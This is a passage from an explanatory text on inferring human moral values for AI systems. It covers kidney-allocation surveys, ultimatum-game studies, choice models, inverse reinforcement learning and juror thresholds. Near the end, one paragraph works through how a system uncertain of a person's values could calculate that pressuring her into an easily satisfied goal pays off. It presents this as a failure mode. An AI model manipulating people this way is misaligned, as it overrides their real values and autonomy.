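A model that predicts that most people would protect a guilty brother has no obvious reason to protect him too, because a prediction about conduct doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. The 2026 study is therefore too quick to treat the mismatch between models' predictions and their decisions as a flaw, on the ground that the decisions don't reflect how relationships affect people. The more serious worry is that the models' answers about what is right hardly change with the relationship, although many people think that family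 ties create real obligations. The study can't show how far these answers depart from people's, because it mainly compares the models with one another, and its human data came from a pilot in which four annotators judged 80 scenarios.

### When people know that they are training a machine

People may behave differently if they know that a machine will learn from their choices, yet designers often treat recorded choices as a sample of how people normally behave.

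Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than 30% of the total.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments. In the first, 213 people accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half the players that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These players rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than players who were told nothing about training. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

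The players who were training the AI may have hoped for better offers in the later session. The second experiment, with 339 people, therefore added a group who knew that the AI would play only with other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the players who had heard nothing about training, and about as many as those who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both training groups also rejected more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair. Treiman and colleagues report test statistics instead of the percentage of offers each group rejected. Calculated from those statistics, the gap on unfair offers was roughly a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another) in the first experiment and two-thirds in the second. These differences are substantial, but the stakes were low. A player's bonus was 5% of what they had earned in one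 randomly chosen round, so rejecting even a $3 offer put only 15 cents at risk.

The same team found the shift again in five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 players, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the team's university, WashU. The researchers also invited players back for another session and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still played differently from those who hadn't, which the team interprets as a new habit. If so, collecting the data changed the people who supplied it before any system acted on the data.

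It isn't clear why people do this. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told the university that players may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Another possible explanation is that players in the training groups felt watched, since in the 2023 paper they saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. The researchers also didn't tell players what the AI would learn from their choices, so two players who rejected the same offer may have intended to teach it different things.

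Treiman and colleagues see the shift as a problem for algorithms that aim to learn unbiased preferences, and it is a problem for a system that must predict how people ordinarily play. But a designer who wants to know how an AI ought to divide money may get better evidence from people who are thinking about what the AI will learn. Similarly, the hospital's judges might choose one patient when they imagine a single case and another when they know they are setting a policy. The hospital should tell the judges whether they are deciding a case or setting a policy, and keep the two sets of answers separate.

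### Asking the same person again

People don't always give the same answer twice, even when the question and its purpose stay the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Their two studies recruited 30 and 82 people. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients' features and switched the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

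Three of the repeated pairs were uncontroversial, with more than 90% of people choosing the same patient. In the second study, people gave their own usual answer to these pairs at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs were controversial, and people departed from their usual answer to them about 10 to 18% of the time across the two studies. In one of them, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 and had waited seven. The patients also differed in weight, dependants and expected working hours. About 63% of all answers favoured the first patient, and on average people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Few of the changes were accidental, because the second study asked people to confirm every choice and they changed their answer at that step on fewer than 2% of the repeated pairs.

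These figures limit how well any learned judge can do. If someone gives their usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will mispredict about 14% of their answers to it. The instability may also not show in the totals. If ten of the hospital's judges switch from X to Y during the week and ten others switch from Y to X, the second survey will again show 70 to 30.

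*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, examined why people's answers change. It analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when more of the patients' features favoured opposite choices. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart in time two sessions were, the less their models agreed. A model fitted to 60 choices will contain some error, so the models would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed, but that error alone would not make the disagreement grow with time.

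Some people seemed to simplify their decisions over the sessions by relying on fewer features. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps with tiredness or attention. A designer should treat the two differently. If a woman comes to believe, after judging 200 pairs, that past crimes shouldn't count against a patient, her later answers represent her better. But if she was just tired one day, that day's answers should count for less. Keswani and colleagues point out that records of choices don't show how or why people change, so a designer would need other evidence, such as the person's own reasons. Whatever the cause, prediction error rates were 5 to 16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for stable people.

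Instability also affects the choice of questions. Long surveys are tiring, so some researchers use active learning, in which a program fits a model to the answers so far, asks about a pair of patients for which another answer would be especially informative, and then fits the model again. If someone has already preferred a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old, the program won't ask about a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old.

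Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to compare active learning with asking about random pairs. When the simulated people changed their values drastically partway through and the patients had many features, active learning did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because it relied on earlier answers that no longer held. With few features, one of the two methods they tested recovered quickly. Active learning also lost its advantage when the program assumed the wrong kind of reasoning, for example by adding up weighted features when the simulated person followed a short series of if-then steps.

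Real people waver most on close pairs, which could be a problem for the method because one version always presents the pair that its model rates closest. When the simulated people gave more variable answers to close pairs, the other version, which tracks its own uncertainty, still learned faster than random questioning. So changes in people's values seem to be a bigger threat to active learning than wavering on hard cases. A designer can check for such changes by repeating a few questions later.

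### Letting people decline to choose

Most of these surveys force people to choose one of two patients. Someone who can't decide must still pick, and that pick looks the same as a firm one. Some experiments therefore add a third option, flipping a coin.

Suppose the hospital adds this option and 50 judges choose X, 10 choose Y and 40 ask for a coin. If the hospital splits the 40 evenly, the result is 70 to 30, the same as in the forced choice. If it drops them, X's share rises to 83%. If it counts the coin as a third choice, X's share is 50%. The answers are the same in each case, so the hospital has to decide what a request for a coin means. It is clearly a vote for a lottery only if the judge thinks the patients have equal claims. The judge might instead be unable to weigh youth against waiting, want to know more about the patients, or not want to be responsible for the outcome.

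*Who Gets the Kidney?* compared how people and language models use the option of flipping a coin. People chose the coin in all kinds of cases, while the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, rarely did. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less than people. The models also rarely chose statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information" when these replaced the coin. When they had to choose a patient, the models agreed more than people did. Across 14 cases, about 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of answers from the eight models listed. If the models' answers were used in place of people's, they would understate disagreement, as would those of the models that Patel and colleagues tested, and they would also show almost none of people's hesitation.

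Training on human answers helped only partly. The researchers had 132 people each judge 40 pairs of patients. They fine-tuned four small models on each person's first 30 decisions and tested them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved its accuracy from 58% to 77% when it had to choose a patient, and from 45% to 66% when it could also choose to flip a coin. The models did learn to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of the cases where they chose it, the person had firmly chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had wanted a coin flip.

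Part of this failure was probably unavoidable. The training examples described the patients but not the person deciding, so a model could not predict that one person would hesitate over a pair that another finds easy. A model could instead predict what share of people would hesitate over a case, and the hospital could send cases with a high predicted share to a committee. The accuracy of those predictions would be a more useful test of whether the model has learned where people are unsure, which accuracy on individual coin flips does not measure.

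## Estimating what people value from their choices

The hospital's 100 judges have said whether they would treat patient X or patient Y, but next month's patients will differ from both. The hospital can still use these choices through preference inference, which means treating the judges' values as unknown numbers and working out which numbers would make their choices likely.

### From choices to weights

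The hospital starts by describing the patients by their features. Suppose X is 20 years younger than Y, and Y has waited four years longer. In the simplest model, each feature has a weight, and the value of treating a patient (its utility, written *U*) is the weighted sum of that patient's features. If *a* is the weight on a year of youth and *w* the weight on a year of waiting, then

*U*(X) − *U*(Y) = 20*a* − 4*w*.

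The hospital also needs a choice model. If all the judges had the same weights and always chose the patient they valued more, the vote would be 100 to 0. Real people waver, especially over close cases, so the usual model gives the probability of choosing X over Y as

*P*(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*U*(X) − *U*(Y)))),

where exp(*z*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. If the two patients have equal utility, the probability is one half. The number β measures how consistently people choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the patient with the higher utility. When the utilities differ by 1, for example, people choose the better option 62% of the time if β is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. Some researchers use a temperature instead, which is 1/β, so a high temperature means erratic choices. The priority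 scores that Freedman and colleagues gave kidney patients come from the same model in another notation, in which a patient's score is exp(β*U*).

The last step is to apply Bayes' rule. Before looking at the votes, the hospital gives each possible set of weights a probability, called its prior. After each vote, it multiplies the probability of each set by the chance that someone with those weights would have voted that way, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

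Suppose the hospital considers only two sets of weights. One favours youth and predicts that a judge will pick X 70% of the time. The other favours waiting and predicts 40%. The hospital starts by giving each set a probability of 50%. If the first judge picks X, the probability of the set that favours youth rises to 64%. If the next judge picks Y, it falls to 47%. After all 100 votes, with 70 for X, the odds in its favour are nearly 100 million to one. These odds show only which set describes the judges better. Both sets could still describe them badly, and neither has to be morally right.

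Some votes are more informative than others. *Inferring Hidden Motives*, by Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), illustrates this with choices about how to split points between oneself and someone else. A choice between two identical splits reveals nothing about the chooser, while a choice with a lot at stake for both people sharply changes the estimate of what the chooser values. Similarly, the hospital would learn more when a judge picks someone two years younger over someone who has waited ten years longer than when a judge picks between two people who are nearly equal.

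### What a 70% share establishes

The formula also works backwards. If 70% of judges choose X, then

β(*U*(X) − *U*(Y)) = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

With only 100 judges, the 95% confidence interval for this figure is about 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to a share for X of 60% to 78%.

The votes determine only the product of β and the difference in utility. The difference could be 0.85 if β is 1, 1.7 if β is 0.5, or 0.17 if β is 5. The same votes could come from judges who saw a large difference between the patients but answered carelessly (low β), or from judges who saw a small difference and answered carefully (high β).

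For many purposes this doesn't matter, because the hospital can set β to 1 and compare the weights. Suppose it also asks about a pair with the same age gap but an eight-year difference in waiting, and the judges split evenly. Then 20*a* = 8*w*, which combined with the first result gives *w* ≈ 0.21 and *a* ≈ 0.085. A year of waiting counts as much as being two and a half years younger. Doubling both weights and halving β would leave that ratio unchanged. Stanley and colleagues note that weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 typically predict the same behaviour as weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Their fitting program often failed to converge until they added a small penalty for large weights.

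The hospital can now make a testable prediction. If one patient is 30 years younger and the other has waited four years longer, 84% of judges should choose the younger one. If only 72% do, part of the model is wrong, perhaps because people don't think being 30 years younger matters one and a half times as much as being 20 years younger.

The unknown β matters when the hospital compares people. Suppose a surgeon chooses patients like X 90% of the time and a magistrate chooses them 60% of the time. With β set to 1 for both, the surgeon's difference in utility is more than five times the magistrate's. If the hospital adds up their utilities, her influence on this case is greater by the same factor, although her choices may have been more consistent only because she was less tired. β also accounts only for errors that are random and more common in close cases. If people err in a consistent direction,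 the hospital can't separate their errors from their values using choices alone.

Leaving out a feature causes a different problem. In the usual dictator game, one player divides a fixed sum between themselves and a passive partner. Someone who gives away half may care about the partner or dislike inequality, and no division of a fixed sum can distinguish the two motives. Stanley and colleagues therefore let the total vary. Given a choice between 3 points each and 3 for themselves with 5 for the partner, a player who cares about the partner would choose the second option, while one who dislikes inequality would choose the first. Stanley and colleagues warn that if a model has no separate term for kindness, its weight on inequality will also reflect kindness. Similarly, if younger patients in the hospital's cases always stand to gain more years of life, the weight on youth will also reflect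 what the judges think about years gained. The hospital can avoid this by including some pairs in which the younger patient would gain no more years than the older one.

### When each person makes only a few choices

So far the hospital has fitted one set of weights to all 100 judges, and those weights may not describe any of them. It could fit a separate model to each judge, but this works badly when each has answered only a few questions. If a judge sees three cases like X and Y and chooses the younger patient every time, the best-fitting difference in utility between the patients is infinite, because a larger difference always makes those three choices more likely.

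A hierarchical model is a compromise between these two approaches. It assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution for the group, and it estimates that distribution and each person's weights together. Suppose that, with β set to 1, the group's average utility difference for this kind of case is 0.85 and its standard deviation is 0.5. The most probable difference for the judge who chose the younger patient three times is then about 1.05, which means a 74% chance of choosing the younger patient again. If the group is more varied, with a standard deviation of 1, the same three choices give an 81% chance. With each further choice, the estimate depends less on the group and more on the judge's own choices.

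If each judge answers only once, the hospital can't estimate how much the judges' values differ. A 70 to 30 split could come from judges who hold firm but opposing views, or from judges who each waver between the two answers. The hospital can tell which only if the same people judge several cases.

In *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017), Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum used this idea to explain how people learn morality. In their model, a learner infers from other people's actions and judgements how much each of them values relatives, friends and strangers, and which principles the group shares. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A visitor usually judges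 only 13 dilemmas per session. The model describes the characters by general features such as age, so an answer about one character is evidence about others. The paper concludes that a limited number of answers is enough to usefully describe both a person's values and the group's.

The drawback is that the model treats unusual people as more typical than they are. After three answers from a judge who would always favour the young, it still predicts only a 74% chance that the judge will do so. The error is larger if the designer has grouped that judge with people whose values are quite different.

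Stanley and colleagues took up a question from this earlier work: whether people really learn about each other in this way. In their Utility Bayesian Model, an observer begins with beliefs about people in general, updates them after each choice a particular person makes, and uses the result to predict that person's next choice. In simulations with 945 pairs of artificial players, the observers' estimates of how much their partners cared about others correlated at 0.89 with the true values after 24 rounds. The correlation was about 0.93 to 0.95 when the partners chose consistently and 0.80 to 0.84 when they chose erratically.

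The team then asked 83 students to watch four computer characters divide points and to predict each character's next choice. One character valued both players' points, one valued only its own, one wanted more for itself and less for the other player, and one wanted less for itself. The researchers scored each model by how poorly it matched the students' predictions, so lower is better. Random guessing scored 13,272. A model that did not learn from the characters' choices scored 10,684, and one that used only the character's most recent choice scored 12,058. The Utility Bayesian Model scored 5,811.

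The researchers also tested more than 15,000 models in which observers sort people into a few types, such as selfish or competitive. The best of these scored about 8,470, even though the characters did come in four types. The comparison somewhat favours the Utility Bayesian Model, because the researchers fitted both models to each student but picked the type-based one using the whole group. The gap is still large, which suggests that people judge how selfish someone is by degrees.

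In a second experiment, 73 students played with one another, sometimes choosing and sometimes predicting each other's choices. The researchers compared 526 formulas for utility, and the best had seven numbers to estimate for each person. Most people gave some weight to a stranger's points but about nine times as much to their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, although predictors initially expected the reverse. So asking people what others value may give a designer a different answer from studying those others' choices.

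Estimates this detailed need many choices from each person. In tests on artificial players, the procedure reliably identified the right formula once each player had made more than 76 choices. The students gave about 120 responses each, while the hospital has one answer from each judge. Adding a group level to the model can't fully make up for the missing answers, because the hospital would still have to estimate the group's distribution from people who had answered more than once.

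### Learning from sequences of actions

Some decisions only make sense as part of a sequence. A nurse who walks past a patient in pain may be indifferent, or may be fetching the key to the medicine cabinet. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward, a score for taking each action in each situation, and the program learns to earn as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program estimates the reward from observed sequences of actions. It also needs a model of what each action leads to, or it couldn't tell that the nurse's walk ends at the medicine cabinet.

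One common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, extends the logistic formula to sequences of actions. When the effects of actions are certain, the probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(total reward), so a sequence with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. With only two possible sequences, this is the earlier formula with β set to 1. The program starts with a guess at the weights and computes how someone with those weights would behave. It compares how often that person would take each action in each situation with how often the real person did. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats.

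Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any conduct, since no action could earn more. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give a less extreme example in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. If someone always picks the first of three options, an observer learns that it is their favourite but not how they rank the other two. Asking people to compare sequences directly can supply some of the missing information.

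An earlier system, MORAL (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), combined the two kinds of evidence. It first learned a separate reward from each demonstrator. It then showed someone pairs of its own attempts at a task, asked which was better, and used Bayes' rule to update the weight on each reward. In one test, a program on a small grid had a built-in reward for fighting a fire and learned from 50 demonstrations that people needed rescuing. It consistently saved all six people after 10 comparisons but needed 25 to find the preferred balance between rescue and firefighting. In another test, the demonstrators disagreed about whether to help people or clean the floor, and the comparisons guided the system towards different mixtures of the two. In both tests, programs with known goals stood in for the demonstrators and the person making the comparisons.

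MORAL puts weights on demonstrators, so its results show whose behaviour to follow but not which values explain it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues put the weights on named values instead. In a step called grounding, their system first learns what each value means in a particular setting from comparisons of how well two courses of action serve it. The system then learns from each person's behaviour how much they care about each value.

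One of their examples shows why we should interpret the weights carefully. A driver who considers speed twice as important as sustainability can take a short route through the city, which scores −1.8 for speed and −2.0 for sustainability, or a highway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. With speed counted twice, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the slower highway even though speed matters more to them. The two-to-one ratio also depends on the units. If the hospital measured waiting in months instead of years, the weight on waiting would be a twelfth as large, though the judges' values would be the same.

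Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on two simulations. In one, firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The method recovered the weights they gave these two aims to within about 0.002, and the learned weights ranked more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences correctly. In the other, drivers crossed a network based on Shanghai's roads and cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and speed. For one type of driver, the learned weights led to exactly the same routes as the drivers' true weights, apart from ties, even though some of the learned weights were wrong.

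| Value | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.15 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Speed | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The method went wrong because faster roads also used less fuel, so a driver who cared only about comfort and speed looked like one who cared about fuel too. The learned weights still ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly, but those routes came from the same network. If the driver bought an electric car and fuel use no longer depended on speed in the same way, a system with the learned weights might choose slower routes to save energy, which this driver doesn't care about. It therefore helps to test learned values in cases where features that usually go together vary independently.

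These results also come from nearly ideal conditions. The system learned what the values meant from thousands of comparisons showing exactly how much better one sequence was than another. It estimated the weights from the simulated people's full decision rules rather than a sample of their behaviour. The method also assumes that everyone understands each value in the same way, that values add up, and that people consider anything else only to break ties. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how well it would work on data from real people.

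### Altruism in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to the behaviour of 300 people in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They wanted to know whether an AI system could learn a group's values by observing people, as a child does, without asking anyone for moral judgements.

Each person controlled a cook in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* and had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. In the first round, the person's onions were near the stove, while a second cook had to walk much further to get theirs. The person could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time and lost them points. Participants didn't know that the second cook was a program. It called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

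Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the variation within each group was larger than the difference between the group averages. The measure also depends on cooking speed, because a slow cook who shares one onion gets a higher figure than a fast cook who shares one.

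The researchers then trained one program on each group to learn how much reward to attach to features of the game, such as whether the other cook has an onion. Both programs learned a high reward for onions in one's own pot. The program trained on Latino participants learned higher rewards than the one trained on White participants for onions on the shared counter and in the other cook's hands. In six new kitchen layouts, with no further training, its ratio of sharing reward to cooking reward was also higher than the other program's.

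A harder test replaced the onions with money. At each step, a program could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer partner, while both had unpredictable expenses. The program trained on Latino participants donated more often. The main advantage of learning a reward is that it can be applied in a new setting like this one, where a system that had only copied moves in the kitchen would have had no moves to copy. But *Culturally-attuned AI* states that the researchers connected onions to money by hand, by treating "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource". The test shows that the learned numbers can produce more giving in a new setting once someone has decided which features correspond. It doesn't show that the people who shared more onions would also give away more money, because the study didn't test them on that.

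The motive is also uncertain. People may have shared because they cared about the other cook, because they wanted to seem kind, or because the calls for help annoyed them. These motives could produce the same moves in the kitchen but different donations. Sharing also changed with experience. In the second round the participants had the worse kitchen, and a random half received help. When they returned to the better kitchen, those who had received help shared roughly twice as many onions per soup as in the first round, while the others showed no significant change. A reward learned from the first round would therefore underestimate how much many of the same people shared a few minutes later.

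Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that the method should scale with more varied data, and that a company could use it to fit a system to a culture before deploying it there. According to the university's article, the method still needs testing with more groups, conflicting values and realistic problems. A program trained on a group's average would also misjudge many members of the group, because they differ so much. A hierarchical model could start with the group's average and adjust to each person's choices, but someone would have to choose the group. The researchers mention that gender and political leaning also influenced how people played, so the same newcomer could get a different starting point depending on how the company grouped people.

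## Telling people's values apart from their mistakes

The logistic choice formula allows only for random mistakes, but many real mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose one of the hospital's judges, a surgeon, almost always chooses the patient whose file lies on top. Most people would attribute this to haste. A program that included file order as a feature would give it a large weight, and next month it would favour patients whose files lay on top. To avoid this, the program would have to distinguish the surgeon's values from her mistakes, which it can't do from her choices alone.

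### Absurd explanations that fit every choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this claim. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, represents what the person values. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and blunders. If π is what the person would do in every situation, a planner and a reward function fit the person when

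*p*(*R*) = π.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the person for longer can't help. Even then, any values fit the behaviour, because there is a planner that would produce π whatever the person valued. The surgeon's choices therefore fit her loving her patients, hating them or being indifferent to them, though some of the explanations that fit are plainly absurd.

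| How the surgeon plans | What she values |
|---|---|
| Fairly well, but hastily | Her patients' health and fair treatment |
| Perfectly | Doing exactly what she does |
| Perfectly badly, always taking the worst option | Avoiding exactly what she does |
| Without regard to any values | Nothing |

An observer can build the perfect planner's values by giving a score of 1 to whatever the surgeon does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate score then reproduces her behaviour, mistakes included. Making the scores negative and having the planner take the action with the lowest score produces the same behaviour.

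In the logistic formula, reversing both the judges' preference and the sign of β leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The hospital's 70 to 30 split fits judges who favour X by 0.85 and have a β of 1. It fits equally well if they favour Y by 0.85 and have a β of −1, which means that they tend to choose what they value less. The hospital ruled out this second explanation by assuming that β is positive, which is reasonable, but the votes provide no evidence for it.

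New cases can separate two features that usually go together, but they can't rule out the absurd explanations, which fit the new cases too. A wrong guess can also lose a lot of value. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the value a system loses by not doing the best thing it could have done. They show that whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

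### Why simpler explanations aren't better ones

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails to tell people's values apart from their mistakes.

If a planner and a reward function together fit the surgeon's behaviour, a program can reproduce that behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd explanations are almost as simple as the behaviour, because they consist of a description of it and a few more lines, such as "score 1 for whatever she would do, then take the highest score".

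A sensible explanation of someone's choices is more complex than an absurd one, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of human planning would have to include the sizes of many such effects. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour absurd explanations.

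Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. One objection is that a short theory might generate most human biases from a few facts about limited time and memory. They answer that such a theory seems extremely difficult to build and would have to assume, wrongly, that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. The point about mirror images holds whether or not they are right. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few symbols, so simplicity can't distinguish what people value from its opposite.

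Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. A programmer could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but only by building the answer into the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the values to be about equally complex would exclude the absurd explanations in the table but not mixtures of them, such as one in which the surgeon is a perfect planner on weekdays and has no values at weekends.

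### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People can tell each other's values from their mistakes, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which values are likely and what approximately rational behaviour looks like. An AI system would also need some of these assumptions, and it couldn't learn them from observed behaviour alone.

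The surgeon's preference for the top file is easy to classify as a mistake because hardly anyone thinks the order of files matters morally. Suppose she also almost always chooses the younger patient. This could be a prejudice against old people or a considered view that the young have had less of their share of life. Someone who calls it a prejudice has already taken a position on whether youth should count. The assumption is therefore least controversial in cases where the hospital hardly needs help, and it decides the moral question in cases where people disagree.

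The hospital could ask the surgeon what she values, but her answer is also behaviour that has to be explained. It reveals her values only if she is honest and knows what they are. Those are fair assumptions about most people most of the time, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have that pair. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he does have it. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimated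 her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Reading a human brain this way is much harder, because nobody has labelled its parts.

Misjudging people's values can also give a system a reason to manipulate them. Suppose a system is 99% confident in its estimate of a woman's values and assigns a 1% chance that she truly values whatever she ends up pursuing. Leaving her alone is worth 10 in either case. Pressuring her into an easily satisfied goal is worth 9 by her original values, but 200 if she truly values the new goal. The expected value of pressuring her is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the system pressures her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar calculation to show that a system may override a person's values even if it thinks the new ones are very unlikely to be genuine.

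Their result applies when an observer assumes nothing about how people plan. Working methods assume a lot about planning, so preference inference can still be useful. But a designer can't defend those assumptions by showing that a model predicts choices well, because an absurd explanation can predict them perfectly.

### What a juror's threshold reveals

An observer can measure some values precisely by making stronger assumptions and studying a narrower kind of decision. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions whose correct answer the person doesn't know. For example, an emergency doctor may have to decide whether to treat someone for a heart attack before the tests are conclusive. Inverse decision theory, which earlier researchers had proposed for doctors' decisions, uses such choices to infer how bad the person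 thinks each kind of error is.

Take a juror who has to convict or acquit. Let *q* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, given the evidence. Let a wrongful conviction cost *c* and a wrongful acquittal cost 1 − *c*, with correct verdicts costing nothing. Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c*, because it is an error only if the defendant is innocent. Acquitting has an expected cost of *q*(1 − *c*). Convicting is at least as good when

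(1 − *q*)*c* ≤ *q*(1 − *c*), which simplifies to *q* ≥ *c*.

The juror's threshold for convicting therefore equals *c*. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, then *c* = 0.9, and she treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, since 0.9/0.1 = 9. A juror with a threshold of 99% treats it as 99 times as bad.

Both jurors would convict a defendant who was certainly guilty and acquit one who was certainly innocent, so an observer learns nothing about *c* from such cases, however many there are. The observer needs cases where guilt is uncertain. Suppose a juror acquits when guilt is 60%, 82% and 88% likely, and convicts when it is 91% and 97% likely. Her threshold must lie between 88% and 91%, so she treats a wrongful conviction as roughly seven to ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

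Laidlaw and Russell calculate how many verdicts an observer needs. Suppose the observer wants an estimate of *c* within ε of the truth and will accept a probability δ of missing it. There must be enough cases on both sides of the threshold. More exactly, for some positive number *p_c*, the chance that a case falls within ε above the threshold must be at least *p_c* × ε, and so must the chance that it falls within ε below. The observer then needs a number of verdicts *m* that satisfies

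*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (*p_c* × ε).

If the probability of guilt is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases, *p_c* is 1. To estimate *c* to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, the observer needs 185 verdicts. If most trials are clear-cut and cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 1,845. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of verdicts needed. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that, in general, no other method could reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

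This ought to encourage anyone who collects human decisions, because people often decide without knowing the facts. Laidlaw and Russell note that earlier researchers expected such uncertainty to make values harder to infer. For the same reason, a designer should be wary of a data set that includes only cases with obvious answers. People may agree on most of those cases even if their values would lead them to very different decisions in harder ones.

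### Jurors who misuse the evidence

Few jurors use all the evidence perfectly. Laidlaw and Russell show that if a juror makes the best use of a limited part of the evidence, an observer can still find her threshold exactly, given enough verdicts. Suppose she ignores phone records and acquits in a trial where guilt is 95% likely with the records and 70% likely without them. An observer who assumed she used the records would infer that her threshold is above 95%, which would mean she treats a wrongful conviction as more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. An observer who knew she ignored them would infer only that her threshold is above 70%. The observer can recalculate the probabilities from the evidence she does use, then apply the same formula for the number of verdicts needed.

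Learning her threshold is harder if the observer doesn't know which evidence she ignores, because the observer must then infer both her method and her threshold from her verdicts. The number of verdicts needed to reach an error of ε can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error may take four times as many. The proof also needs a technical condition to rule out certain cases where her verdicts match those of someone using different evidence at one threshold but not at others. If there are many possible pieces of evidence and she uses only a few, the number of verdicts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible pieces.

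An observer who knows only that the juror's verdicts are close to the best possible can't determine *c*, even from unlimited verdicts. The observer also needs to know the true probability of guilt in each case, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge is rarely possible in practice. Recovering *c* also requires that jurors minimise expected cost, but research in behavioural economics suggests that people often don't.

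A juror's overconfidence would also mislead the observer. If she feels 95% sure whenever the evidence supports only 90%, she may convict at 90% even though she considers a wrongful conviction 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A well-calibrated juror who considers it nine times as bad would reach the same verdicts. This is a smaller version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and an observer can solve it only with other evidence, such as how often she is right when she says she is 95% sure.

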